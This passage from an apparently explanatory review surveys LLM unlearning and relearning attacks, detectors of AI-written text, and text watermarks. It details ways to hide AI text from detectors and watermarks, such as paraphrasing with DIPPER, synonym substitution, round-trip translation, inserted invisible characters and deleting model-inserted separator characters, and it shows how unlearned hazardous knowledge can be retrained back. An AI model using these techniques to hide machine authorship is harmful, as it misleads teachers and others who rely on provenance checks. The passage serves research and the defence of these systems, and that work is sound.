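| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | Computer science | 94% → 58% | 89% → 88% |
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | Medicine | 79% → 36% | 66% → 61% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | Computer science | 78% → 38% | 94% → 89% |
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | Retracted | 85% → 44% | 88% → 55% |
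| Llama 3 8B, NPO with retain set | Medicine | 72% → 27% | 56% → 15% |

In the first three rows, forgetting barely carried over to the other questions, and Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress surface patterns. The last two rows are exceptions. For the retracted papers, accuracy on the other questions fell by 33 points, but their ROUGE-L fell only from 95% to 83%, so many of the answers may have changed in wording more than in content. In the Llama run, scores on both sets of questions did collapse. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also dropped from 65% to 47%, so general damage could account for at least part of the apparent forgetting.

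The remaining accuracy is also hard to interpret. Some of the questions are true-or-false or multiple-choice, so a model can get them right by guessing, and it may be able to infer the answers to others from related papers. A retain-only model would show how much of the accuracy comes from guessing and inference, but the study doesn't have one because building it would mean repeating the pretraining.

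### What should count as unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that remove the influence of a precisely specified dataset, so that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a retain-only model, which is trained without that data. They instead classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, and training on "I don't know" as refusal.

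For example, a developer might train a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use. After unlearning, the model might fail every problem in that dataset but keep the general skill it gained from them. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a model trained without the solutions would also have the skill, which can't be determined from a low score on the original problems. The scope of a request can also be unclear. A request to forget Stephen King could refer to his biography, his novels or discussions of the film adaptations. Someone has to decide where the boundary lies as a matter of policy, because a dataset can't determine it.

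This standard doesn't suit every purpose. A developer who wants a model to be useless for building weapons has no reason to match a retain-only model if that model could work out the dangerous steps from ordinary chemistry. Yoon, Jun and No accept that such goals are worthwhile and object only to giving them the same name. But the definition affects which method ranks best. In Skow and colleagues' results, gradient difference is the best of the three methods at suppressing answers in other languages, but its average of 110.5% overshoots the retain-only model.

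### A claim of durable forgetting

Singh and colleagues argued in 2025 that unlearning can last if the training is gentle enough to continue for longer. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It is at most log 2, so no single question can dominate the training as it can under gradient ascent.

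JensUn's main benefit comes at the start of training. Let q be the probability of the next word in "No idea". The size of the gradient is 2(1 − q) for an ordinary KL loss and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JensUn. If q is 0.001, these are about 2.0 and 0.007. The KL loss therefore starts with large updates that damage the model's other abilities, while JensUn starts with small ones that give the retain-set term of the loss time to take effect.

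The test covered 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. Singh and colleagues asked each question in 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions and answers in front, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every answer was wrong. Before unlearning, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters knew 76% of the facts by this measure. They then trained the unlearned models further on either unrelated text or the retain set, which has questions of the same kind on the same topics:

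| Method and unlearning steps | After unlearning | After training on unrelated text | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 200 | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| RMU, 200 | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The result for gradient difference shows that a model can fail on every paraphrase and still have most of the knowledge. JensUn did much better. Almost none of the forgotten facts returned after 400 steps of training on the retain set, a test close to the same-form relearning that reversed gradient ascent on TOFU. Even training on forget-set questions about two of the five topics recovered only 5% of the facts about the other three after 200 updates, and 15% after 1,000. An automated judge rated the unlearned model's general answers about as good as the original model's.

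However, this durability depends on the longer training. After the default 200 steps, the model scored zero on all the paraphrases, but training on the retain set then brought accuracy back to 23%, nearly a third of the original level. The method also benefited from using five paraphrases of each question during unlearning, which fits the finding that varied wording helps.

Larger unlearning requests are harder. On a benchmark about famous people, questions could still retrieve 6% of the answers when JensUn was used to remove ten people, and 17% when it was used to remove twenty. With fill-in-the-blank sentences, the figures were 16% and 20%. These sentences supply the wording and omit only the fact, much as in the experiment with the names, though the original model was also better at them than at questions.

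All five historical topics were in English, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that testing in other languages might expose failures. Skow and colleagues didn't test JensUn, so it is unknown whether it would reach more than the 18% of languages that RMU reached. No retain-only model exists for facts from pretraining, so nobody can calculate R for these results. A model that has learned to say "No idea" is refusing by Yoon, Jun and No's definition, no matter how hard the refusal is to undo.

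*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tested JensUn on other data, found that some of the knowledge it was meant to remove remained, and proposes a revised version that leaves less. In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) report that also training on the model's internal activations reduces leakage under reworded questions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that reduces how much knowledge relearning recovers, even when the models compared had forgotten equally well beforehand.

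A model can also resist relearning because its general behavior has collapsed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that Llama models unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions after a little further training, while some others regained little because of such a collapse. This explanation is unlikely for JensUn, which still gives good general answers.

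Retraining an unlearned model on the forget set is the harshest test, and *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method does badly on it, despite a near-perfect score from an LLM judge beforehand. Some recovery is unavoidable because the training data contain the answers, and even a model trained only on the retain set would learn them. The useful measure is therefore how quickly the answers return. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" answers quickly relearned the TOFU content. The paper's own method slowed this, but its model still learned the answers faster than one that had never seen them.

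## Paraphrase and detectors of AI-written text

Someone testing whether a model has unlearned something can ask it more questions, but someone checking whether a chatbot wrote an essay often has only the essay as evidence, and rewording changes it.

### How detectors score a text

Some detectors run a text through an ordinary language model to see how predictable each token is. Researchers call them zero-shot detectors because they need no labeled examples of human and AI writing. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compute the score

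(log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where log p(x) is the log probability of the text. The mean μ and standard deviation σ describe what this log probability would be if the model redrew each token from its own predictions and left the text before it unchanged.

If the model gives "budget" a probability of 0.5, "plan" 0.3 and "proposal" 0.2 after "The committee approved the", the average log probability is −1.03. Continuing with "budget" (−0.69) raises the score, while continuing with "proposal" (−1.61) lowers it. Over a whole passage, machine-written text typically scores about 3 and human text about 0, because language models choose likely words more often than people do. But text sampled exactly according to the scoring model's own probabilities would also score 0 on average, so the method works best on generators that pick the most likely words more often than such sampling would.

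A second zero-shot detector, Binoculars, corrects for unusual topics. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The text had a log perplexity (the average negative log probability per token) of 2.20, far above the average even for human text, so a test based on perplexity alone would have classified it as human-written. Binoculars divides the log perplexity by the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a second, similar model. Both numbers are high on a strange topic, and their ratio here was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified the text as AI-written.

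Trained classifiers instead learn from labeled human and AI texts, often by fine-tuning a small language model such as RoBERTa. They can pick up any difference in style or vocabulary between the two groups, but they may fail on genres or generators missing from their training data.

Replacing single words with synonyms mainly disrupts zero-shot detectors, because a synonym is usually less likely than the word the generator chose, while much of the style stays the same. When a language model paraphrases the text, it changes nearly every token choice, but the new text is also machine-generated.

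### DIPPER and the search through stored outputs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduces DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters. It was trained on different English translations of the same novels, so it learned to reword and reorder whole paragraphs while keeping their content. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector DetectGPT caught 70.3% of GPT-2's texts before paraphrasing and 4.6% after one pass through DIPPER. By an embedding measure, 94% of these paraphrases were at least as close in meaning to their originals as two human translations typically are to each other.

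Most of the other detectors caught few of the GPT-2 texts even before paraphrasing. GPTZero, a commercial product, caught 14% and OpenAI's classifier 22%. RankGen, a model for judging how well a passage continues a prompt, flagged more texts after paraphrasing, rising from 13.5% of the originals to 28.5% of the paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to the paraphrases being worse continuations.

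As a defense, they proposed that companies look for the source of a suspicious text among their own models' outputs:

1. The company stores everything its model writes.
2. When somebody submits a text, a program finds the most similar stored output.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the program reports that the model wrote the text.

With 15 million stored outputs and a 1% false positive rate, this defense caught 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. The best search method was BM25, which ranks texts by shared words and gives rare words more weight. In one test it caught 95% of paraphrases, compared with 75% for a search with embeddings. Even a heavily paraphrased text evidently keeps enough names and technical terms to identify its source. The defense still compares wording, but with one particular source rather than with human writing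 in general.

A detector that checks text against a database of a chatbot's past outputs needs about 50 tokens to work well, and with 20 it caught fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases. It can't cover open models that people run on their own computers, and storing every conversation puts users' privacy at risk. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found that repeated paraphrasing cut its accuracy from 100% to below 60%. They also showed how the database could incriminate an innocent student. If a teacher asks the chatbot to paraphrase the student's essay, the paraphrase enters the database, and the original essay then matches it. This worked every time they tried it. The same could happen without malice if a student asks a chatbot to improve an essay, dislikes the result and hands in the original.

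### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that detection must get harder as models improve. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. Any detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Averaging the best possible true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

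AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The bound is a theorem, but the prediction also assumes that better models bring TV closer to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, sorting the vocabulary into just five groups of tokens to make the calculation possible. More recent evidence doesn't show such a trend. The research institute Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on text that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from short prompts. Each detector missed at most 1% of the texts. When the models imitated particular authors, the detectors missed 10 to 18% of the texts, and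 about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. TV therefore depends on the user's request as well as the model's capability.

In reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the bound above applies to a single text. If a detector can examine n independent texts from the same source, the TV between human and AI collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. To reach an AUROC of A, the best detector needs on the order of (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A)) texts, where TV is the value for a single text, so halving it quadruples the number needed. Longer texts help for the same reason.

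Suppose AI and human texts differ only in one phrase, which occurs in 55% of AI texts and 45% of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.1. A detector that checks a single text for the phrase has an AUROC of 0.55. If it counts how many of 100 texts from the same source contain the phrase, its AUROC rises to about 0.92, and with 400 texts it exceeds 0.99.

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, confirmed that averaging scores over more documents makes reworded AI text distinguishable again. They recommend judging several texts by the same author to reduce false accusations. But several essays by one student are not independent samples of human writing, so if the student uses a phrase typical of AI text as often as an AI does, each additional essay makes the false accusation look more certain.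 A fair test would have to compare the essays with writing the student is known to have done alone.

### The same edits on human and AI text

Most studies of rewording edit only the AI texts and compare them with unedited human ones. But people also use paraphrasers, translation programs and grammar tools on their own writing, so Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied the same edits to human and AI texts. They tested nine detectors, seven zero-shot and two trained, on a sample of 1,440 human and 720 AI texts from each of two collections, RAID and DetectRL. For each detector, they used half of the unedited human texts to set a threshold that flags 1% of them, and kept that threshold for all edited texts.

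The table shows results on RAID for two zero-shot detectors (Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT) and the two trained classifiers (RADAR and a version of RoBERTa):

| | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, no edits | 0.854 | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.724 |
| AUROC, DIPPER on AI texts only | 0.935 | 0.913 | 0.857 | 0.814 |
| AUROC, DIPPER on both | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
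| AI texts caught, no edits | 74% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| AI texts caught after DIPPER | 68% | 59% | 21% | 19% |
| AI texts caught after synonym substitution | 30% | 22% | 16% | 17% |
| Human texts flagged after DIPPER | 14% | 20% | 3% | 7% |

After DIPPER paraphrased the AI texts, Binoculars had a higher AUROC but detected fewer of them. This is possible because AUROC compares every AI text with every human text, while the detection rate counts only the AI texts above the threshold. Before paraphrasing, 74% of the AI texts were above the threshold, so they outscored nearly all human texts. For the AUROC to be 0.854, the other 26% must have outscored about 44% of the human texts on average, since 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.44 is about 0.854. After paraphrasing, 68% were above the threshold, and the other 32% must have outscored about 80% of the human texts on average. DIPPER made the undetected AI texts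 look much more machine-like on average, but pushed more texts below the threshold than above it.

The AI texts that Binoculars missed came mostly from particular generators. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones perfectly, but its AUROC for MPT, an older model without chat training, was only 0.43 when MPT used random sampling. Each of the nine detectors did best on a generator that always picks the most likely token and worst on one that samples, which fits how the zero-shot scores work.

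Paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered the detection rate of all nine detectors on RAID, but of only three on DetectRL. Five detectors caught more of the AI texts in DetectRL after paraphrasing, including Binoculars, which rose from 73% to 78%, and one stayed the same. A single pass through a general paraphraser is therefore no longer a reliable way to hide AI text from these detectors.

The higher AUROC is also misleading if honest writers use paraphrasers. When DIPPER paraphrased both the human and the AI texts, Binoculars scored 0.81, below its 0.854 on unedited texts. Across all detectors and edits in both collections, Shill and Nandi found 31 statistically significant gains in AUROC when they edited only the AI texts. None remained significant when they edited the human texts too.

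Synonym substitution did more to hide AI text. It replaced about a fifth of the words and kept the meaning better than DIPPER did, by an embedding measure, yet it cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. It also lowered the scores of human texts, but by less than half as much, so it caused almost no false positives. The trained classifiers, RADAR and RoBERTa, started with low detection rates, which fell by a third and a quarter respectively. Their AUROC hardly reflects this loss, falling by only 0.008 for RADAR and 0.028 for RoBERTa.

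Translating a text into another language and back affected the two types of detector differently. On DetectRL, it cut the share of AI texts that Binoculars detected from 73% to 9%. RADAR still detected 43% of the AI texts, about the same as before, but it also flagged 37% of the translated human texts. RADAR appeared to improve when only the AI texts were translated, with its AUROC rising from 0.92 to 0.96, but its AUROC was 0.55, little better than guessing, when the human texts were translated too.

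The highest false-positive rates came from character edits that readers can't see. After Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters, a detector based on plain log probability flagged 98% of the human texts on RAID and all 1,440 on DetectRL. Binoculars flagged 62% and 31%, respectively. The edit disrupted nearly every run of three characters, so a document with a few stray invisible characters from a website is probably much less likely to trigger a detector. Removing the invisible characters with a program returned the log-probability detector's false-positive rate on RAID to 1%. Synonym substitution can't be reversed this way, because the original words are gone.

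Text length also affects detection, and again the effect varies by detector. When texts were cut to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%, with no increase in false positives. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts of that length as AI-written.

These rates affect how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and the students who submitted them ran them through DIPPER first. At the RAID rates, Binoculars flags 68 of them and nine of the 900 human-written essays, so about one flag in eight is false. If the other students also ran their essays through DIPPER, Binoculars flags 126 of theirs, and most of the flagged students wrote the original essay themselves.

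### The paraphraser's own signature

DIPPER is itself a language model, and Shill and Nandi conclude that it leaves its own statistical signature on a text. Rivera Soto and colleagues found a similar effect in Reddit comments written by three chat models. Paraphrasing the comments with DIPPER raised the AUROC of the detector Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.83, and using TinyStyler, a small model that rewrites text in a given author's style, raised it to 0.92. But paraphrasing with GPT-4o mini lowered it to 0.68, so a paraphraser's signature doesn't always make text easier for a particular detector to flag.

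StyleDetect, which compares writing style, held up better. It turns each text into a vector that is similar for texts by the same author, whatever their topic, and compares it with the vectors of 100 known AI texts. Its AUROC was 0.98 on the original comments, 0.99 after GPT-4o mini paraphrased them and 0.89 after DIPPER did. The known examples give it an advantage over Binoculars, but they alone don't explain the result, because a detector that used the same examples to compare meaning reached only 0.73 on the original comments. The 0.99 may overstate how well StyleDetect handles paraphrasing, because GPT-4o mini was also one of the three models that wrote the original comments.

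Paraphrasing also overwrites part of the earlier signature. Shill and Nandi tried to use this to improve detection by paraphrasing each text five times and scoring the paraphrases. The average Fast-DetectGPT score of AI texts fell from 4.56 to −0.50, and that of human texts from −0.24 to −1.68. The gap shrank by three quarters, and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The paraphraser had made both groups resemble its own writing, which in this case scored as less machine-like than the human originals.

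A language model usually leaves a fainter trace in human text it rewrites than in text it writes from scratch. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91 to 94% of text written by a model at a 1% false positive rate, but only 15 to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

### Commercial detectors and honest writers

Current commercial detectors rarely flag human writing that no AI has touched. Three independent tests used texts from before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, covered six genres from restaurant reviews to novels, Epoch AI used blogs, fiction and scientific papers, and Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used abstracts of academic papers. They found these false-positive rates:

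| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0% | 0% | not tested |

A detector that makes no errors on 306 texts could still have a true error rate of 1%, and an average can hide a high error rate in one genre. Originality.ai, for example, flagged 10% of Epoch AI's fiction passages. None of the tests reports separate results for non-native speakers, although Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which earlier commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48 to 76% of English-test essays by non-native writers.

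The rates also depend on which verdicts count as detections. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero about 85%. A flag is therefore weak evidence of whether the model supplied the content or only polished the sentences. Karr and colleagues call the edits light and compare them to permitted assistance, but they also asked Gemini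 to make the text sound more human and didn't limit it to correcting grammar. The detectors may flag fewer texts from students who only have a chatbot fix commas.

Among unedited abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 27% in theology but only 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues see this as a sign that detectors treat fields unevenly, but it is more likely that theologians used AI more. Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, and it would have flagged about 20 if it misjudged a quarter of human theology prose.

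Ordinary paraphrasing left much AI text detectable. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that GPTZero, Copyleaks and QuillBot's detector still caught 81 to 84% of paraphrased DeepSeek texts, and that Copyleaks and QuillBot's detector produced no false positives. Tools built for evasion, however, evaded most detectors in several independent tests, though results for the same detector varied widely between studies.

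Experienced readers can identify AI-written text better than most software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), people who often write with language models judged 300 articles, some of them reworded to avoid detection. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one article. But even perfect detection of who chose the words wouldn't establish who did the thinking. To find that out, Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the author to explain the work.

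## Paraphrase and watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately puts into its model's text, unlike the accidental patterns that the detectors in the previous section look for. Because the developer knows the pattern, it can calculate how often unmarked text would match it by chance. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have built watermarks that hide the pattern in word choice, which paraphrasing changes.

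### How a green list works

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Before the model chooses a token, a program combines a secret key with one or more of the preceding tokens and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator puts a share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
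3. The program adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the token's probability by e^δ relative to the red ones.
4. The model draws its next token from the changed probabilities.

In the earlier example, the model gives the next word "budget" a probability of 0.5, "plan" 0.3 and "proposal" 0.2. If only "plan" is green and δ is 2, its probability rises to 0.76. But predictable text carries little of the watermark. If a red token has a probability of 0.99, the combined probability of the alternatives rises only from 0.01 to 0.07, even if all of them are green.

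The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It rebuilds the list for each of the T tokens and counts the green ones, g. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)), so the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

If T is 200, γ is 0.25 and half the tokens are green, z is (100 − 50)/6.12, or about 8.2. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked texts, and a score of 8.2 would almost never occur by chance.

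### What edits do to the score

Suppose someone replaces 25% of the tokens at random. A token keeps its raised chance of being green only if both it and the tokens that determine its list are unchanged. If one earlier token determines the list, 0.75², or 56%, of the tokens meet this condition. If four earlier tokens determine it, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, do. The other tokens are green a quarter of the time, as they would be without a watermark.

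| Earlier tokens that determine the list | Tokens that keep the signal | z for 200 tokens | z for 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| One | 56% | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Four | 24% | 1.9 | 3.9 |

With four earlier tokens and a threshold of 2.33, the detector would catch only about a third of the edited 200-token texts. Longer texts are easier to detect because the excess of green tokens grows in proportion to the text's length T, while the standard deviation grows with √T, so quadrupling the length doubles z.

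The watermark in the first row, from *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2024), uses the same green list throughout. It survives edits best, but anyone with enough marked text can find the unusually common tokens and then avoid them, or use them to forge the mark. Lists that depend on more of the context are harder to work out but easier to disrupt.

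Random replacement is also a fairly mild attack. The United Nations University describes a 2025 method that rewrites the tokens where the model had the most choice. If 100 of a text's 200 tokens carry the whole signal, replacing 50 of those 100 removes half the signal even with a fixed list, while replacing 50 tokens at random would remove only a quarter.

A user can even defeat a context-dependent watermark without changing any of the model's words. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* quotes the reasons OpenAI gave in 2024 for not releasing an earlier watermark. One was that users could ask the model to put a special character between all the words, then delete the character themselves. While the model writes, the special character helps determine each list. After the user deletes it, the detector rebuilds the lists from different context, and the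 score falls to about the level of unmarked text.

### SynthID-Text and the model's own odds

A green list makes some words more likely than the model would have made them, so it can lower the quality of the text. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and uses in Gemini, avoids this by holding a tournament between possible next tokens:

1. For each round of the tournament, the key and a few preceding tokens give every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1.
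2. The program draws many tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats, and pairs them up.
3. In each pair, the token with the higher score wins, and a coin flip settles ties.
4. The winners meet in the next round, with new scores, until only one is left. The model writes that token.

In a tournament with one round and two entrants, if "plan" scores 1 and the other two words score 0, "plan" wins whenever the program draws it at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. With other keys, "plan" scores 0 and usually loses, and its probability averaged over all keys is still exactly 0.3. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages more because winners tend to have high scores. If the model gives one token all the probability, all the entrants are the same and the tournament adds no signal.

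*AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a page by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, objects that a watermarked model will sometimes choose a less precise word because the algorithm favors it. This is a fair criticism of green-list watermarks. SynthID-Text's key can also lead to the less precise word, but no more often than ordinary random sampling would. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) cites a test in which Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

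However, SynthID-Text is no better protected against edits. Each token's score depends on the tokens before it (four in Google's published setup), so the last row of the table above gives the share of tokens that would keep their signal.

### A limit on how much randomness the key uses

Scott Aaronson proposed Gumbel-max, another watermark that preserves the model's average probabilities, while working at OpenAI in 2022. The key and the context fully determine the next token, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, makes the choice partly random.

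樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, explains the idea with a sentence about the weather that could continue with "warm" or "cold", each with a probability of 0.5. Half of the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 0.7 and the other half lower it to 0.3, so the average stays at 0.5. Each key reduces entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next word is, from 0.693 to 0.611. This uses up 12% of the available randomness, whereas Gumbel-max would use all of it. textGrain lets the developer set a limit on this percentage and then makes the signal as strong as the limit allows.

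Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated how this affects detection after editing. As the number of tokens n grows, they let the share of tokens that still carry the watermark shrink as n^(−p) and the model's uncertainty about each token shrink as n^(−q). In the long run, the basic version of textGrain is detectable if p + q is below 1/2, while for Gumbel-max, 2p + q has to be below 1. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, for example, only Gumbel-max is detectable.

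The difference disappears if q is zero, meaning that the model's uncertainty doesn't change with the length of the text. Both conditions then require p to be below 1/2, so the number of surviving tokens has to grow faster than √n. The theorem therefore mostly concerns highly predictable text, such as code or mathematics, and doesn't establish how many edits an ordinary essay can take. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a toy watermark that loses just as much entropy but remains detectable where textGrain is not, so the weakness comes from how textGrain is built.

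Mistral, a French AI company, addresses the repetition with Gumbel-max and several secret keys. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) reports detection rates of 91 to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Marking the meaning of sentences

Since a paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning, some researchers put the watermark in the meaning. SemStamp, one of the first semantic watermarks, works like a green list for whole sentences. It uses the key and an embedding of the previous sentence to choose which regions of the embedding space are green. The model then writes candidates for the next sentence until one lands in a green region. The full paraphrase of the committee sentence, for example, would probably land in the same region as the original.

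The drawback of watermarking sentences instead of tokens is that a text has far fewer of them. If a 200-token passage has ten sentences and all are green with γ = 0.25, z is 5.5. With a token-level watermark, the same passage would reach 8.2 with only half its tokens green. If a paraphrase then moves half of the sentences to random regions, the sentence-level z falls to about 2.7.

Paraphrasers also change where sentences begin and end. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that most of the paraphrases had a different number of sentences from the original. For example, one sentence about three baseball players became two. The sentence after such a split follows a different sentence than before, so the detector checks it against the wrong regions even if its meaning is unchanged. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased texts watermarked with SemStamp, the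 detection rate fell from 91% to 22% at a 5% false positive rate. Randomly deleting a fifth of the sentences lowered it to around 50%.

AliMark replaces the dependence on the previous sentence with a secret sequence of bits. Each sentence has to match the next block of the sequence, and its bits depend on which side of several secret directions its embedding lies. The detector tries merging each pair of neighboring sentences and splitting each sentence in half, which may undo some of the paraphraser's changes. It aligns the bits from each attempt with the secret sequence using a version of edit distance and keeps the best score. These repeated attempts also give human text more chances to score high, so the threshold has to be set using human texts scored the same way.

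*SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removes the watermark's dependence on sentence order. For each answer, the program picks one side of each secret direction and keeps only candidate sentences on those sides, so reordering the sentences does not affect the watermark. The model tends to repeat itself when every sentence has to lie in the same region, so the program also filters out candidates that are too similar to earlier sentences in wording or meaning.

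They compared five schemes after paraphrasing whole paragraphs. KGW is the green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and PMark is another semantic watermark:

| Scheme | Detected after paraphrase, at 1% false positives | Quality ranking against unmarked text | Tokens generated per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 30–70% | worse | 1 |
| SynthID-Text | under 30% | better | 1 |
| SemStamp | 30–70% | about the same | 64 |
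| PMark | 30–70% | better | 100 |
| SAMARK | at least 70% | better | 47 |

The semantic schemes take a lot of computation because the model writes dozens of sentences for each one it keeps. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly afford to run its largest model that way, which is probably one reason the big developers chose token watermarks despite their weakness.

The quality rankings are harder to believe. SynthID-Text keeps the model's average probabilities unchanged, so there is little reason to expect its text to be better than unmarked text. The ranking may reflect chance differences, or features that have little to do with quality. The poor result for KGW is more plausible, because a green list distorts the model's choices. That distortion may also explain why KGW survived paraphrasing better than SynthID-Text, since a stronger push toward certain words leaves a stronger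 signal.

### Every designer's scheme wins

Watermark designers usually test their own schemes, and the results depend heavily on who runs the comparison. Huo and colleagues report that SAMARK detects up to 90.2% of texts after paraphrase at a 1% false positive rate. *SEMFIELD* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) compares its own method with twelve others, including SAMARK and AliMark. The best of the twelve on each of three models averaged 77.6 to 81.7%, while the two versions of SEMFIELD averaged 88.2 to 90.4%.

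Even those averages somewhat overstate performance on paraphrased text, since they combine four kinds of paraphrase with unedited text. If SEMFIELD detected every unedited text, its average on the paraphrases alone would be between 85% and 88%. The three models were also small, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and all 500 prompts came from news articles. SAMARK's lower score may be due as much to these conditions as to any fault in the method.

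SEMFIELD itself is simple. The key determines one random direction ω in the embedding space. At each step the model writes 64 candidate sentences, and the program keeps the one that moves the sum A of all the sentence embeddings furthest toward that direction. The score is

Z = ω·A / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖ is the length of A. Changing the order of the sentences can't change their sum, so it can't change the score either, provided the sentences themselves stay intact.

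For any fixed human text, Z follows a standard normal distribution over all possible keys, which gives the false-positive rate. But a developer would use one key for many texts, and texts with similar embeddings get similar scores. If the key's direction were close to the embeddings of football reports, the detector could flag far more than 1% of human football reports and hardly any recipes. An average rate over many keys would not show this. Semantic watermarks therefore need false-positive tests for each subject with the key that the developer will use.

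A watermark carried by the meaning of sentences may also survive when a student reads a watermarked answer and then writes the same points in the same order from memory. Detecting it helps trace where the ideas came from, but flagging the student would be wrong if the school only forbids machine-written wording.

### Watermarks in the sand

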